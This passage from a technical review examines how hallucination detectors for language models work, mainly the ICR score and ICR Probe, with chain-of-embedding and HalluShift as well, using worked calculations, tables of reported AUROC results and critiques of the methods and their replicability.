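Each half is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Comparing both distributions with their average makes the result symmetric and keeps it finite when one of them contains a zero. Zhang and colleagues give the result's range as 0 to 1, which requires measuring it in bits, with base-2 logarithms. The earlier maximum of 0.69 comes from using natural logarithms.

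### A worked example

Suppose attention gives three context tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares two possible updates, with their projections after softmax.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | ICR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Projections of update A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.010 bits |
| Projections of update B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.365 bits |

For update B, the average of the two distributions is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The attention half of the formula is 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), which is 0.565 + 0 - 0.200, or 0.365. The other half contains the same numbers in reverse order, so the score is also 0.365. For update A, the two halves are about 0.0105 and 0.0096, and the score is their average, 0.010.

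Zhang and colleagues interpreted update A as driven by attention and update B as driven by the MLP block, but the calculation did not use the output of either block.

### Length, normalisation and other details

The ICR score is meant to compare directions, but it also depends on the length of the update. The projection in step 3 equals the update's length multiplied by its cosine with the token's hidden state, and scaling the inputs to softmax changes its output. For update A, the projections before softmax could have been 1.79, 1.10 and 0. An update half as long in the same direction would give 0.90, 0.55 and 0. Softmax would then give about (0.47, 0.33, 0.19), and the score would rise from 0.010 to 0.039 bits.

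Long updates concentrate the distribution on the tokens with the largest projections. If an update has length 50 and its cosines with two tokens are 0.3 and 0.2, the projections are 15 and 10, and softmax gives the first token almost 150 times the weight of the second. Update lengths vary from layer to layer, so a difference in ICR score between two layers may be due to length rather than direction.

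Step 3 divides by the length of the context token's hidden state, ‖x_j‖, in both the paper's equation and its pseudocode. This prevents a token from getting a large projection just because its hidden state is long. Dividing by the length of the current token's hidden state would not prevent this, because that length is the same for every context token.

The context includes the current token, whose hidden state after the layer includes the update. This biases the projection towards the token itself. For example, if the old hidden state has length 10 and a perpendicular update has length 5, the update's projection is 0 onto the old state but 2.2 onto the new one.

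The treatment of the 20 selected tokens could matter more. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode applies softmax over all the tokens, selects 20, and calculates the divergence without rescaling the selected weights to sum to 1. By contrast, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) calculates the entropy of the most attended tokens after rescaling their weights.

Suppose three selected tokens receive nearly all the attention (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) but only a tenth of the projection weight (0.06, 0.03 and 0.01). With rescaling, the projections become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is 0.010 bits, the same as for update A. Without rescaling, the score is 0.31 bits. Only the score without rescaling depends on how much of the update points towards unselected tokens, so a replication needs to state which version it uses.

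*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* combines the attention heads by averaging their probabilities, while Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode averages their logits, which gives more influence to heads with strong preferences. If one head splits its attention 98% to 2% between two tokens and another splits it evenly, averaging the probabilities gives 74% to 26%, while averaging the logits gives 87.5% to 12.5%.

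Some later papers use the name "ICR Probe" for a detector that isn't built on this score. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes ICR Probe as measuring cosine similarity or drift between neighbouring reasoning steps, which is a different quantity. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) calls the inputs "internal-conflict" features and trains a different network on them. The results these papers report for "ICR Probe" may not apply to the published method.

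### The profile across layers

Zhang and colleagues calculated average ICR scores for Qwen2.5-7B on four question-answering datasets. The scores were low in layers 0 to 3, rose from layer 4, peaked around layers 10 to 15, and declined after layer 21. The pattern varied little between datasets. Zhang and colleagues interpret it to mean that attention first collects nearby context, MLP blocks then add stored knowledge, and attention then refines the result.

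This is nearly the opposite of the evidence that motivated the score. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study of arithmetic by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, which they summarise as finding that MLP blocks matter most in early and late layers and attention in the middle ones. Galeone and colleagues also found that late MLP blocks contributed most to moving Gemma 2-2B towards cautious words. Those studies used different tasks and measures, so their findings and the ICR results could both be right. But if the ICR score shows which block dominates, the mismatch needs an explanation, which Zhang and colleagues don't give.

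The profile's consistency between datasets suggests that it is mostly a property of the model, as Zhang and colleagues argue. This doesn't settle the question, because the length of the updates and the similarity between tokens' hidden states are also partly properties of the model, and either could shape the profile.

The score does carry information about hallucination. Zhang and colleagues used the score from one layer at a time, without training a classifier, to separate hallucinated from correct answers on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. These are the best layers:

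| Model | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 0.745 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 0.731 |

In Qwen2.5, ten layers had an AUROC above 0.7. That is good for a single number, given that a hidden state contains thousands. However, choosing the best of several dozen layers somewhat inflates the figures. HaluEval is also a questionable test, since *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reached 0.98 on it using only the text of the answers.

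### Does a low score mean attention dominates?

When an attention head reads from a token, the vector it writes doesn't generally point towards that token's hidden state, though the interpretation assumes it does. Each head multiplies the hidden states it reads by a learned value matrix and then a learned output matrix, which can turn a vector in any direction. For example, a head might read a token for "Paris" and write a vector that means "the subject is a city".

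A small example shows how far the score can mislead. Suppose two context tokens have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which this layer leaves unchanged, and attention gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The example ignores the current token's attention to itself.

In the first case, the value and output matrices swap the two coordinates and double them. Attention therefore writes 0.9 × (0, 2) + 0.1 × (2, 0) = (0.2, 1.8), and the MLP block writes nothing. In the second case, the matrices map everything attention reads to zero, and the MLP block happens to write (2, 0).

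| Source of the whole update | Update | Projections after softmax | ICR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | (0.2, 1.8) | (0.17, 0.83) | 0.44 bits |
| MLP block | (2, 0) | (0.88, 0.12) | below 0.001 bits |

The score gets both cases backwards. Real layers are unlikely to be this extreme, and the interpretation may work reasonably well for heads that copy what they read, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will.

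Attention sinks create a related difficulty, because some of the heads that direct spare attention to the first token seem to do very little. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* used interventions to test which heads could be considered inactive, and found that on average more than 12% were. Step 1 averages the logits of all heads, including those that write little to the stream. If inactive heads pull the average towards the first token, the update is likely to point elsewhere and the score will be high, even if the MLP block contributed little.

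Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the score with direct measures, such as the length of each block's output, or test it by switching blocks off. *TriLens* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison. It applies the logit lens separately to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Its features are the entropies of the resulting predictions, which measure how widely each prediction spreads its probability. A classifier trained on these features beat ICR Probe in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.12 AUROC.

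That is some evidence that measuring the blocks separately gives a better detector. It doesn't show whether the ICR score tracks the blocks' contributions, because *TriLens* compares only the detectors' accuracy. The logit-lens entropies in *TriLens* also contain information about the model's predictions that the ICR score lacks. For one model, the ICR Probe figures match to four decimal places those Zhang and colleagues published for Gemma-2, so that part of the comparison probably reused old results.

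Zhang and colleagues' account could be tested directly with little computation. Projecting each block's output onto the update gives attention a share of a_l·u / ‖u‖² and the MLP block a share of m_l·u / ‖u‖², and the shares add up to 1. If the account is right, tokens with low ICR scores should have high attention shares, at least within a layer. To allow for reinforcement, a researcher could also run the MLP block without attention's output in its input and measure how much m_l changes. A low score with a small attention share would fit the account only if m_l depended heavily on attention's output.

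### How much of the signal comes from attention?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the detector needs the attention pattern. They replaced it with a uniform one, which gives every token the same weight, and used the resulting scores from all layers in the trained ICR Probe. They also varied the number of tokens kept. The results below are AUROCs for Gemma-2. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, HotpotQA asks questions that require several facts, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

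| Version of the score | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score, 20 tokens | 0.8436 | 0.8142 | 0.8409 | 0.8001 |
| Uniform attention | 0.7993 | 0.7765 | 0.7829 | 0.7723 |
| Full score, 5 tokens | 0.8117 | 0.7830 | 0.8172 | 0.7926 |
| Full score, 30 tokens | 0.8431 | 0.8005 | 0.8360 | 0.8005 |
| Full score, all tokens | 0.8289 | 0.7853 | 0.8327 | 0.7918 |

Replacing the attention pattern with uniform attention lowered AUROC on HaluEval from 0.844 to 0.799. Across the four datasets, the uniform version kept between 83% and 91% of the full score's advantage over chance. The comparison with attention helps, but most of the signal comes from how the update's projections are spread over the context tokens. A detector can use that spread without assuming which block caused it.

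The score normally keeps the 20 most attended tokens, but a uniform distribution has no top 20. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the uniform version used all tokens or kept the top 20 from the model's real attention. If it kept those 20, attention still determined which projections counted.

They describe the score with uniform attention as equivalent to the entropy of the projection distribution. That is close but not strictly true. The exact relationship holds for KL divergence, which van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, uses to measure how concentrated each attention head is. For a distribution P over T tokens and the uniform distribution U,

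KL(P, U) = log T - H(P)

where H is entropy. With T fixed, a lower entropy always means a larger KL divergence. For Jensen-Shannon divergence, the formula is

JSD(P, U) = H(M) - ½H(P) - ½ log T

Here M is again the average, (P + U) / 2. Its entropy also depends on P, and this extra term can change the order of two distributions:

| Distribution | Entropy | KL divergence from uniform | Jensen-Shannon divergence from uniform |
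|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.92 bits | 0.66 bits | 0.167 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.00 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.191 bits |

The first distribution is more concentrated by entropy but closer to uniform by Jensen-Shannon divergence. The two measures will usually agree in practice, so the mistake probably has little effect on the ablation. Still, replacing the divergence with entropy would produce a different feature.

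The number of tokens matters less than the attention pattern. Keeping 5 tokens lowers AUROC by up to 0.032 compared with keeping 20, and using all of them lowers it by up to 0.029. Zhang and colleagues suggest that selecting tokens filters out irrelevant positions. They also report that going from 20 to 30 tokens changes the results by less than 0.5% on every dataset, but their own figures include a drop of 0.014 on SQuAD. The 20-token figures are the same as their headline results for Gemma-2. If they chose 20 by looking at these figures, the headline results are slightly too high, though the effect is probably minor because the gaps between 20 and 30 tokens on the other three datasets are small.

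In their ablation, Zhang and colleagues tested the projections alone and with attention, but not attention alone, which would have been a useful comparison. Van Dijk's results suggest that attention alone might also have done well. Van Dijk's detector ignores the updates and gives a logistic regression one number per attention head, the KL divergence of the head's attention from uniform, averaged over the answer. It reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA with three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

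These figures aren't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' because the models differ and because one number per head gives the classifier far more features than one number per layer. It's still possible that attention and the updates carry much of the same information about hallucination. A researcher could test this on the same Gemma-2 answers by replacing the projections with a uniform distribution, keeping the real attention pattern, and training the same classifier.

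## The ICR Probe, a detector built from all layers

The ICR score from one well-chosen layer separates hallucinated from correct answers fairly well. The ICR Probe uses the scores from every layer, in the hope that their pattern across the network is more informative than any single score. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it beat SAPLMA, the single-layer probe described earlier, in 10 of 12 comparisons. The average gain was 0.025 AUROC, and about two-thirds of that came from one dataset.

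### From an answer to a score

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is the answer "The Cree." to a question about a First Nations group in Canada. It has five tokens, counting a space and a line break at the end. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the detector would process it like this:

1. Run the model on the question and answer, keeping the hidden states and attention scores.
2. Calculate the ICR score of each answer token at each layer. Five tokens and 42 layers give 210 scores.
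3. Average each layer's scores over the tokens. If the five scores at layer 21 were 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, that layer's average would be 0.2.
4. Feed the 42 averages into a small neural network, which outputs a number between 0 and 1.

The probe receives 42 numbers for every answer, regardless of length. Averaging the scores across tokens discards information about which token had an unusual score, so one wrong name in a long answer has little effect on the probe's input.

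The network has layer sizes (L, 128, 64, 32, 1), where L is the number of layers in the language model. Each unit has one weight per input and one constant, so for 42 layers the parameters are:

| Step | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 42 inputs to 128 units | 42 × 128 + 128 | 5,504 |
| 128 to 64 | 128 × 64 + 64 | 8,256 |
| 64 to 32 | 64 × 32 + 32 | 2,080 |
| 32 to 1 | 32 + 1 | 33 |
| Total | | 15,873 |

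Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each hidden layer, adds another 448.

A hidden state has about 4,000 numbers, so the ICR Probe's input is about 1% of the size of a single-layer probe's. Zhang and colleagues compare the ICR Probe's 16,000 parameters with 110,000 for SAPLMA. They may have misplaced a decimal point, because counting SAPLMA's parameters the same way gives about 1.09 million with 4,096 inputs. But the parameter count is a weak argument for using all layers, because a linear probe on one hidden state needs only 4,097 parameters.

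Zhang and colleagues trained the network for 50 passes through the data, halving the learning rate whenever the validation loss had not improved for five passes. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. If they computed the validation loss on the test set, the results are slightly too high.

They chose the network's depth by testing one to five layers on Gemma-2's TriviaQA answers. AUROC was 0.641 with one layer, 0.740 with two, 0.789 with three, 0.800 with four and 0.801 with five. The four-layer figure matches their main result for that dataset, so they seem to have chosen the depth using test results. This probably matters little, since a fifth layer made almost no difference.

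### The original results

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. They sampled 10,000 items from each dataset, using 80% for training and 20% for testing.

They compared the ICR Probe with two other trained detectors, SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe (SEP). SEP is a linear probe that predicts how much the model's answers would vary in meaning if it answered the same question repeatedly. They also tested three methods that need no training: perplexity, length-normalised entropy and LLM-Check, which uses attention patterns. The table gives AUROC, and its "untrained" rows show the best result from these three methods.

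| Model | Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Best untrained | 0.745 | 0.653 | 0.720 | 0.777 |
| | SEP | 0.643 | 0.642 | 0.636 | 0.783 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.819 | 0.775 |
| | ICR Probe | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Best untrained | 0.737 | 0.650 | 0.686 | 0.700 |
| | SEP | 0.658 | 0.636 | 0.647 | 0.752 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.775 | 0.823 |
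| | ICR Probe | 0.800 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| Llama-3-8B | Best untrained | 0.651 | 0.640 | 0.672 | 0.701 |
| | SEP | 0.738 | 0.720 | 0.654 | 0.712 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| | ICR Probe | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.798 | 0.733 |

The ICR Probe's AUROC is 0.05 to 0.10 higher than SAPLMA's on SQuAD but only 0.02 to 0.04 higher on HaluEval and HotpotQA. If half of the 2,000 test answers are hallucinated, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01. A single gain of 0.02 could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain gains in all six comparisons on HaluEval and HotpotQA.

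On TriviaQA, the ICR Probe performs worse than SAPLMA on two of the three models, by 0.054 on Qwen2.5 and 0.033 on Llama-3. Zhang and colleagues used the version of TriviaQA without supporting documents, so the model had to answer from memory. A score meant to detect stored knowledge entering the stream should be most useful in this setting. The score may work less well when the prompt is only a short question, because there is little context to compare the update with.

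The ICR Probe also outperformed semantic entropy itself in all 12 comparisons, by up to 0.094, but its lead on TriviaQA was only 0.010 to 0.012. Semantic entropy requires sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, but it needs no labelled answers, so it would be a reasonable alternative on TriviaQA if the extra computation is acceptable.

The results are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they decided which answers to the SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA questions were hallucinated. They write that their labels come from annotated hallucination datasets. HaluEval fits that description, but the other three datasets provide questions and reference answers, not labelled model answers.

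They also don't specify which layer SAPLMA used, although in Azaria and Mitchell's tests that choice made a bigger difference than most of the gains here. Besides using more layers, the ICR Probe uses updates and attention instead of hidden states and averages over the tokens. The comparison therefore doesn't show that using all layers beats using a well-chosen single layer.

### Smaller and larger models

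Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other sizes of Qwen2.5. The ICR Probe beat SAPLMA on all four datasets at both sizes, by an average of 0.038 at 3 billion parameters and 0.039 at 14 billion. At 7 billion, the average lead was only 0.009 because the probe scored lower than SAPLMA on TriviaQA.

| TriviaQA, AUROC | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.752 | 0.823 | 0.776 |
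| ICR Probe | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.785 |

The ICR Probe's performance hardly changes with model size, while SAPLMA's jumps at 7B and falls again at 14B. The jump could be due to a lucky choice of layer for the 7B model or a difference in how the models' answers were distributed. Either way, these runs suggest that the ICR Probe isn't consistently worse on TriviaQA.

### How much do the extra layers add?

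Comparing the ICR Probe with the best single layer's ICR score would test the all-layer idea more directly. Zhang and colleagues report both results for HaluEval but don't compare them.

| Model | Best single layer, no training | ICR Probe, all layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.731 | 0.844 | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.769 | 0.800 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.015 |

Adding the other layers improves detection a lot in Gemma-2 but only a little in Llama-3. The true gains may be slightly larger, because the single-layer figures are for the best layer. Even so, one number from Llama-3's layer 10 achieves most of the full detector's performance.

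Zhang and colleagues studied the contribution of different layers only in Gemma-2, the model with the largest gain. They removed the scores from early layers (0 to 13), middle layers (15 to 28) or deep layers (29 to 41), a grouping that omits layer 14.

| Layers removed | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| Early | 0.783 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.789 |
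| Middle | 0.777 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.720 |
| Deep | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.766 |

The ICR Probe paper concludes that the middle layers are critical. This holds for three of the datasets, where removing these layers lowers the detector's score by 0.06 to 0.10. On HaluEval, removing the deep layers lowers the score by 0.115, compared with 0.066 for the middle layers. Early layers matter least on every dataset, and removing them lowers the SQuAD detector's score by only 0.01.

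Removing any group lowers the detector's score, so no group is fully redundant in Gemma-2. But the detector still reaches at least 0.72 with a third of its inputs missing, which means the groups share much of their information. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether they retrained the network after each removal. If they didn't, some of the drop comes from giving the network a kind of input that wasn't in its training data.

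### Transfer to other datasets

A detector is more useful if it works on questions unlike those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on each dataset and tested it on the other three. For Gemma-2, every AUROC was at least 0.66. AUROC fell by an average of 8.6% from the training dataset to a new one, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for SEP.

The results for Llama-3 are worse:

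| Trained on | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.755 | 0.629 |
| SQuAD | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.729 | 0.566 |
| HotpotQA | 0.778 | 0.735 | 0.798 | 0.593 |
| TriviaQA | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.675 | 0.733 |

The probe trained on SQuAD scores only 0.566 on TriviaQA, not far above chance, and the one trained on HotpotQA scores 0.593 on TriviaQA. These two scores contradict Zhang and colleagues' statement that all the values are above 0.6.

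Transfer among HaluEval, SQuAD and HotpotQA is good, averaging 0.74 for Llama-3 and 0.73 for Qwen2.5. HaluEval's question-answering items come from HotpotQA questions, which helps explain why a probe trained on HotpotQA does better on HaluEval than one trained on HaluEval itself. Transfer from these three datasets to TriviaQA averages only 0.60 for Llama-3 and 0.66 for Qwen2.5.

Perplexity needs no training and does better on TriviaQA than the best transferred ICR Probe. Its AUROC is 0.701 for Llama-3 and 0.697 for Qwen2.5, compared with 0.629 and 0.690 for the probe. Someone with no labelled answers from a similar task might get better results with perplexity.

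Zhang and colleagues attribute the probe's transfer to the stable pattern of ICR scores across datasets. But that pattern is an average over all answers, and it can stay the same even if the difference between hallucinated and correct answers, which a detector depends on, changes. The probe's smaller drop compared with SAPLMA could also come from its smaller input, since a network with 42 inputs has fewer ways to learn the topics of its training questions than one with thousands.

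### Scores for individual tokens

The ICR Probe is meant for whole answers, but Zhang and colleagues also applied it to single tokens in three examples. In these examples, a low score means the token looks hallucinated.

| Answer | Correct answer | Words and digits | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 hectares | 100 ha | "1" 0.34, "8" 0.99, "5" 0.27, "hectares" 0.04 | point 0.21, space 0.96, line break 0.98 |
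| The Vietnam War draft. | Conscription in the United States | "The" 0.98, "Vietnam" 0.19, "War" 0.28, "draft" 0.17 | full stop 0.99, space 0.03, line break 0.99 |
| The Cree. | The Cree | "The" 0.54, "Cree" 0.55 | full stop 0.78, space 0.06, line break 0.99 |

The ICR Probe paper concludes that the probe flags key tokens in wrong answers, while common words and punctuation add noise. The tokens "Vietnam" and "draft" fit this account. The space after the full stop is a clear example of the noise, scoring 0.06 in the correct answer and 0.03 in a wrong one.

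The first example fits less well. The token "hectares" has the lowest score, which Zhang and colleagues count as a success, but the unit is correct and the number is wrong. One of the wrong digits, "8", scores 0.99. The probe may be detecting that something earlier in the answer was wrong rather than locating the error. "Cree", the key token in the correct answer, scores only 0.55.

Averaging the token outputs gives 0.54 and 0.52 for the two wrong answers and 0.58 for the correct one, which barely separates them. The detector itself averages the ICR scores before they enter the network, so these averages don't measure its accuracy, but they show how much the uninformative tokens can dilute the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest using this finding to improve the method. One experiment would be to average only over names, numbers and other content words.

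### Which version produced the results?

The method's description in the main text differs from its pseudocode in ways that affect a replication.

| | Main text | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Four-layer network | Logistic regression |
| Combining tokens in training | Mean | Maximum, with a comment calling it the mean |
| Combining tokens in use | Mean | Mean |
| High output means | Not hallucinated | Hallucinated |

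The depth experiment suggests that the researchers used the network rather than logistic regression. Logistic regression is a one-layer network, and the one-layer version reached 0.641 on TriviaQA, far below the reported 0.800.

The maximum is probably a mistake too, because training on the maximum and then using the mean would give the network mismatched inputs. In the example with five scores at layer 21, the maximum is 0.5 and the mean is 0.2. The gap would tend to grow with longer answers, which are more likely to contain an extreme score.

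In the token examples, as in the main text, low outputs indicate hallucination. Getting the direction wrong turns an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20, which is easy to notice on labelled data but could go undetected without labels. The version in *OpenHalDet* reverses the direction, using 1 for hallucination. It also has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and trains for 15 passes instead of 50.

Zhang and colleagues link to a public code repository. Anyone replicating their work should look there for the classifier, the averaging and the labels before comparing results.

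### What it takes to run

The ICR Probe needs a model with open weights, because companies that offer models only through an interface don't usually expose hidden states or attention scores. It also needs labelled answers for training. Running it on an answer takes one pass through the language model, and the small network adds almost no computation.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as real-time detection, but the average over tokens isn't final until the answer is complete. A system could keep a running average as the model writes, but it would have to store the hidden states of earlier tokens, which models don't normally keep during generation. Alternatively, it could feed the finished answer back through the model, which gives the same hidden states apart from rounding.

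Storing the hidden states is manageable. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, 4,000 tokens take about 33 megabytes per layer, or about 1 gigabyte for 32 layers. Each score involves only two neighbouring layers, so a program that calculates scores as it goes can discard the rest.

Attention scores are a bigger obstacle. The standard method calculates a score for every pair of tokens and writes the whole matrix to the graphics processor's memory. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a faster method that processes the matrix in blocks without storing it. Most fast attention code now does something similar, so the scores aren't available for a detector to use afterward.

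A researcher can switch back to the slow method in the Transformers library by selecting the "eager" option, which is covered in Hugging Face's *Attention backends*. The memory needed for the matrix rises with the square of the text's length, which is a problem for long documents but not for short trivia questions. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) puts the matrix for a layer with 32 heads at about 1 gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000.

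The slow method usually returns attention weights, while the ICR score starts from logits. The score can still be computed from the weights because, for a given token and head, the logarithm of each weight is its logit minus a constant. Averaging these logarithms over the heads and applying softmax removes the constants and gives the same distribution as applying softmax to the averaged logits, provided that no weight has been rounded to zero.

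Volodichev and colleagues wrote code that collects attention statistics during the fast calculation or just after it. Collecting these statistics for five published detectors slowed Qwen3-8B by 16% at 2,000 tokens and by 1.4% at 35,000. On one 7,200-token text with a 785-token answer, their method needed 23 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 2.1 gigabytes for storing the attention weights.

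The ICR score isn't one of the statistics they implemented. It can't be computed entirely within the attention step, because it also needs the layer's update, which isn't available until the MLP block has run. But a dedicated implementation could still avoid most of the overhead, because it needs attention scores only for the answer's tokens, averaged over heads. For a 100-token answer in a text of 4,000 tokens, that is 400,000 numbers per layer, compared with 512 million in the full attention matrices.

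## Measuring the change from one layer to the next

The ICR score compares each update with the layer's attention pattern. A simpler approach ignores attention and treats a token's hidden states as a path from the original token vector, x_0, to the final hidden state, x_L. Several detectors use the shape of this path to predict whether an answer is hallucinated. The evidence for these detectors is weaker than their main reported scores suggest, partly because simple choices, such as whether to rescale the states first, can change which of two paths counts as straighter.

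### Four measures of a path

Most path-based detectors use some version of these measures, where u_l is the update at layer l:

- **Relative update size** is ‖u_l‖ / ‖x_(l-1)‖, the length of the step compared with the state it starts from.
- **Cosine distance between adjacent states** is 1 minus the cosine of x_(l-1) and x_l. It is 0 if the state changes only in length.
- **Angle between successive updates** is the angle between u_(l-1) and u_l. It is 0 degrees if the path continues straight ahead and 180 if it doubles back.
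- **Length ratio** is the sum of all the ‖u_l‖ divided by the net displacement ‖x_L - x_0‖. It is 1 for a straight path and higher for a winding one.

Suppose a three-layer model takes a token through the states (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 2).

| Step | Update | Relative size | Cosine distance | Angle from previous update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.29 | |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | (-1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 90° |
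| (0, 1) to (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 90° |

The path has length 3 and a net displacement of 2.24, so its length ratio is 1.34. A straight path to the same endpoint in three equal steps has a ratio of 1. A path measure can distinguish the two, but a probe on the last layer can't because its input is (0, 2) in both cases. The path measure helps detect hallucination only if correct and hallucinated answers take different paths.

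### Chain-of-embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, proposed a detector that needs no labels and no training. It averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives one path, h_0 to h_L, for the whole answer. It then calculates two features:

Mag = (1/L) × sum of ‖h_l - h_(l-1)‖ / ‖h_L - h_0‖

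Ang = (1/L) × sum of angle(h_(l-1), h_l) / angle(h_0, h_L)

Mag is the length ratio divided by the number of layers. Ang uses the angle between adjacent states, not between updates, so it doesn't measure how sharply the path turns. In the example, Mag is 0.45 for the winding path and 0.33 for the straight one. Ang is 0.33 for both because each path rotates the state by 90 degrees without reversing direction.

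In Qwen2-7B, correct answers had higher Mag and lower Ang than incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues compare this to human thinking, where careful reasoning takes a less direct route than a snap judgement. *The Geometry of Truth* (2025) starts from nearly the opposite conjecture, that factual content follows smooth, convergent paths and hallucinated content oscillates. Both ideas could be true, since a path can make a long detour without oscillating, but the contrast between them shows that intuition is a poor guide to which path shape should be treated as a sign of hallucination.

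Wang and colleagues combine the features in two ways. CoE-R is Mag - Ang, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. CoE-C represents each step as an arrow in a plane, with the distance between the two states as its length and the angle between them as its direction. The score is the length of the average arrow. CoE-C doesn't divide by the net displacement, so doubling every hidden state doubles the score.

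CoE-C is meant to fall as the angles grow, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Adding the same amount to every angle rotates all the arrows together and leaves the length of their average unchanged. Only differences between the angles lower the score. Consistent with this, CoE-C's AUROC in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B was within 0.016 of the AUROC for distance alone in every domain. In Llama-2-7B, the gap was sometimes larger, up to 0.09.

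The table gives average AUROC for seven models in the original tests and five in a re-run by Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*. "Best rival" is the best of ten other detectors that need no labels.

| Domain | Best rival, original | CoE-R, original | CoE-C, original | CoE-R, re-run | CoE-C, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Reasoning | 0.552 | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.668 | 0.643 |
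| Knowledge | 0.561 | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.590 | 0.585 |
| Understanding | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.645 | 0.633 |

In the re-run, the method was weakest on knowledge questions, where both scores fell just below 0.5 for Qwen2-1.5B. CoE-R also scored 0.01 to 0.05 lower in the re-run on the three models that both studies tested, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the drop.

The averages also obscure a failure on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, where CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.384, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Distance alone reached 0.749, so the angle term must have tended to rank answers in the wrong order. Someone using the method without labels could not detect this.

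Combining path shape with the model's own probabilities seems to improve detection. Averaged over six benchmarks, Miao and colleagues got 0.595 from token probabilities, 0.662 from CoE-R and 0.697 from the two together. Adding a third signal, which compares attention updates with the changes they cause in later MLP outputs, raised this to 0.718. They used labelled answers to choose the weights for combining the signals, so the combination isn't entirely label-free.

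Trained probes do better than chain-of-embedding when suitable labels exist. *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on six reasoning datasets with DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. A linear probe scored between 0.71 and 0.84, and chain-of-embedding between 0.50 and 0.65. But trained probes can fail badly on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested it on three sets of mathematics and theorem questions. It scored 0.46 to 0.48, while the two chain-of-embedding scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.75.

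### HalluShift

Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *HalluShift*, trained a classifier on the changes between layers that are two apart. For each token of an answer, they:

1. took the hidden state and the attention vector at layer l, and again at layer l + 2;
2. applied softmax to each vector and calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two resulting distributions, which is the least movement needed to turn one into the other;
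3. calculated the cosine similarity between the two original vectors;
4. averaged each of these measurements over all the tokens.

The method also uses features based on the model's token probabilities, such as the lowest confidence in the answer and the average change in confidence from one token to the next. A small neural network takes all the features and outputs a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The labels came from BLEURT, an automatic measure of how closely an answer matches a reference.

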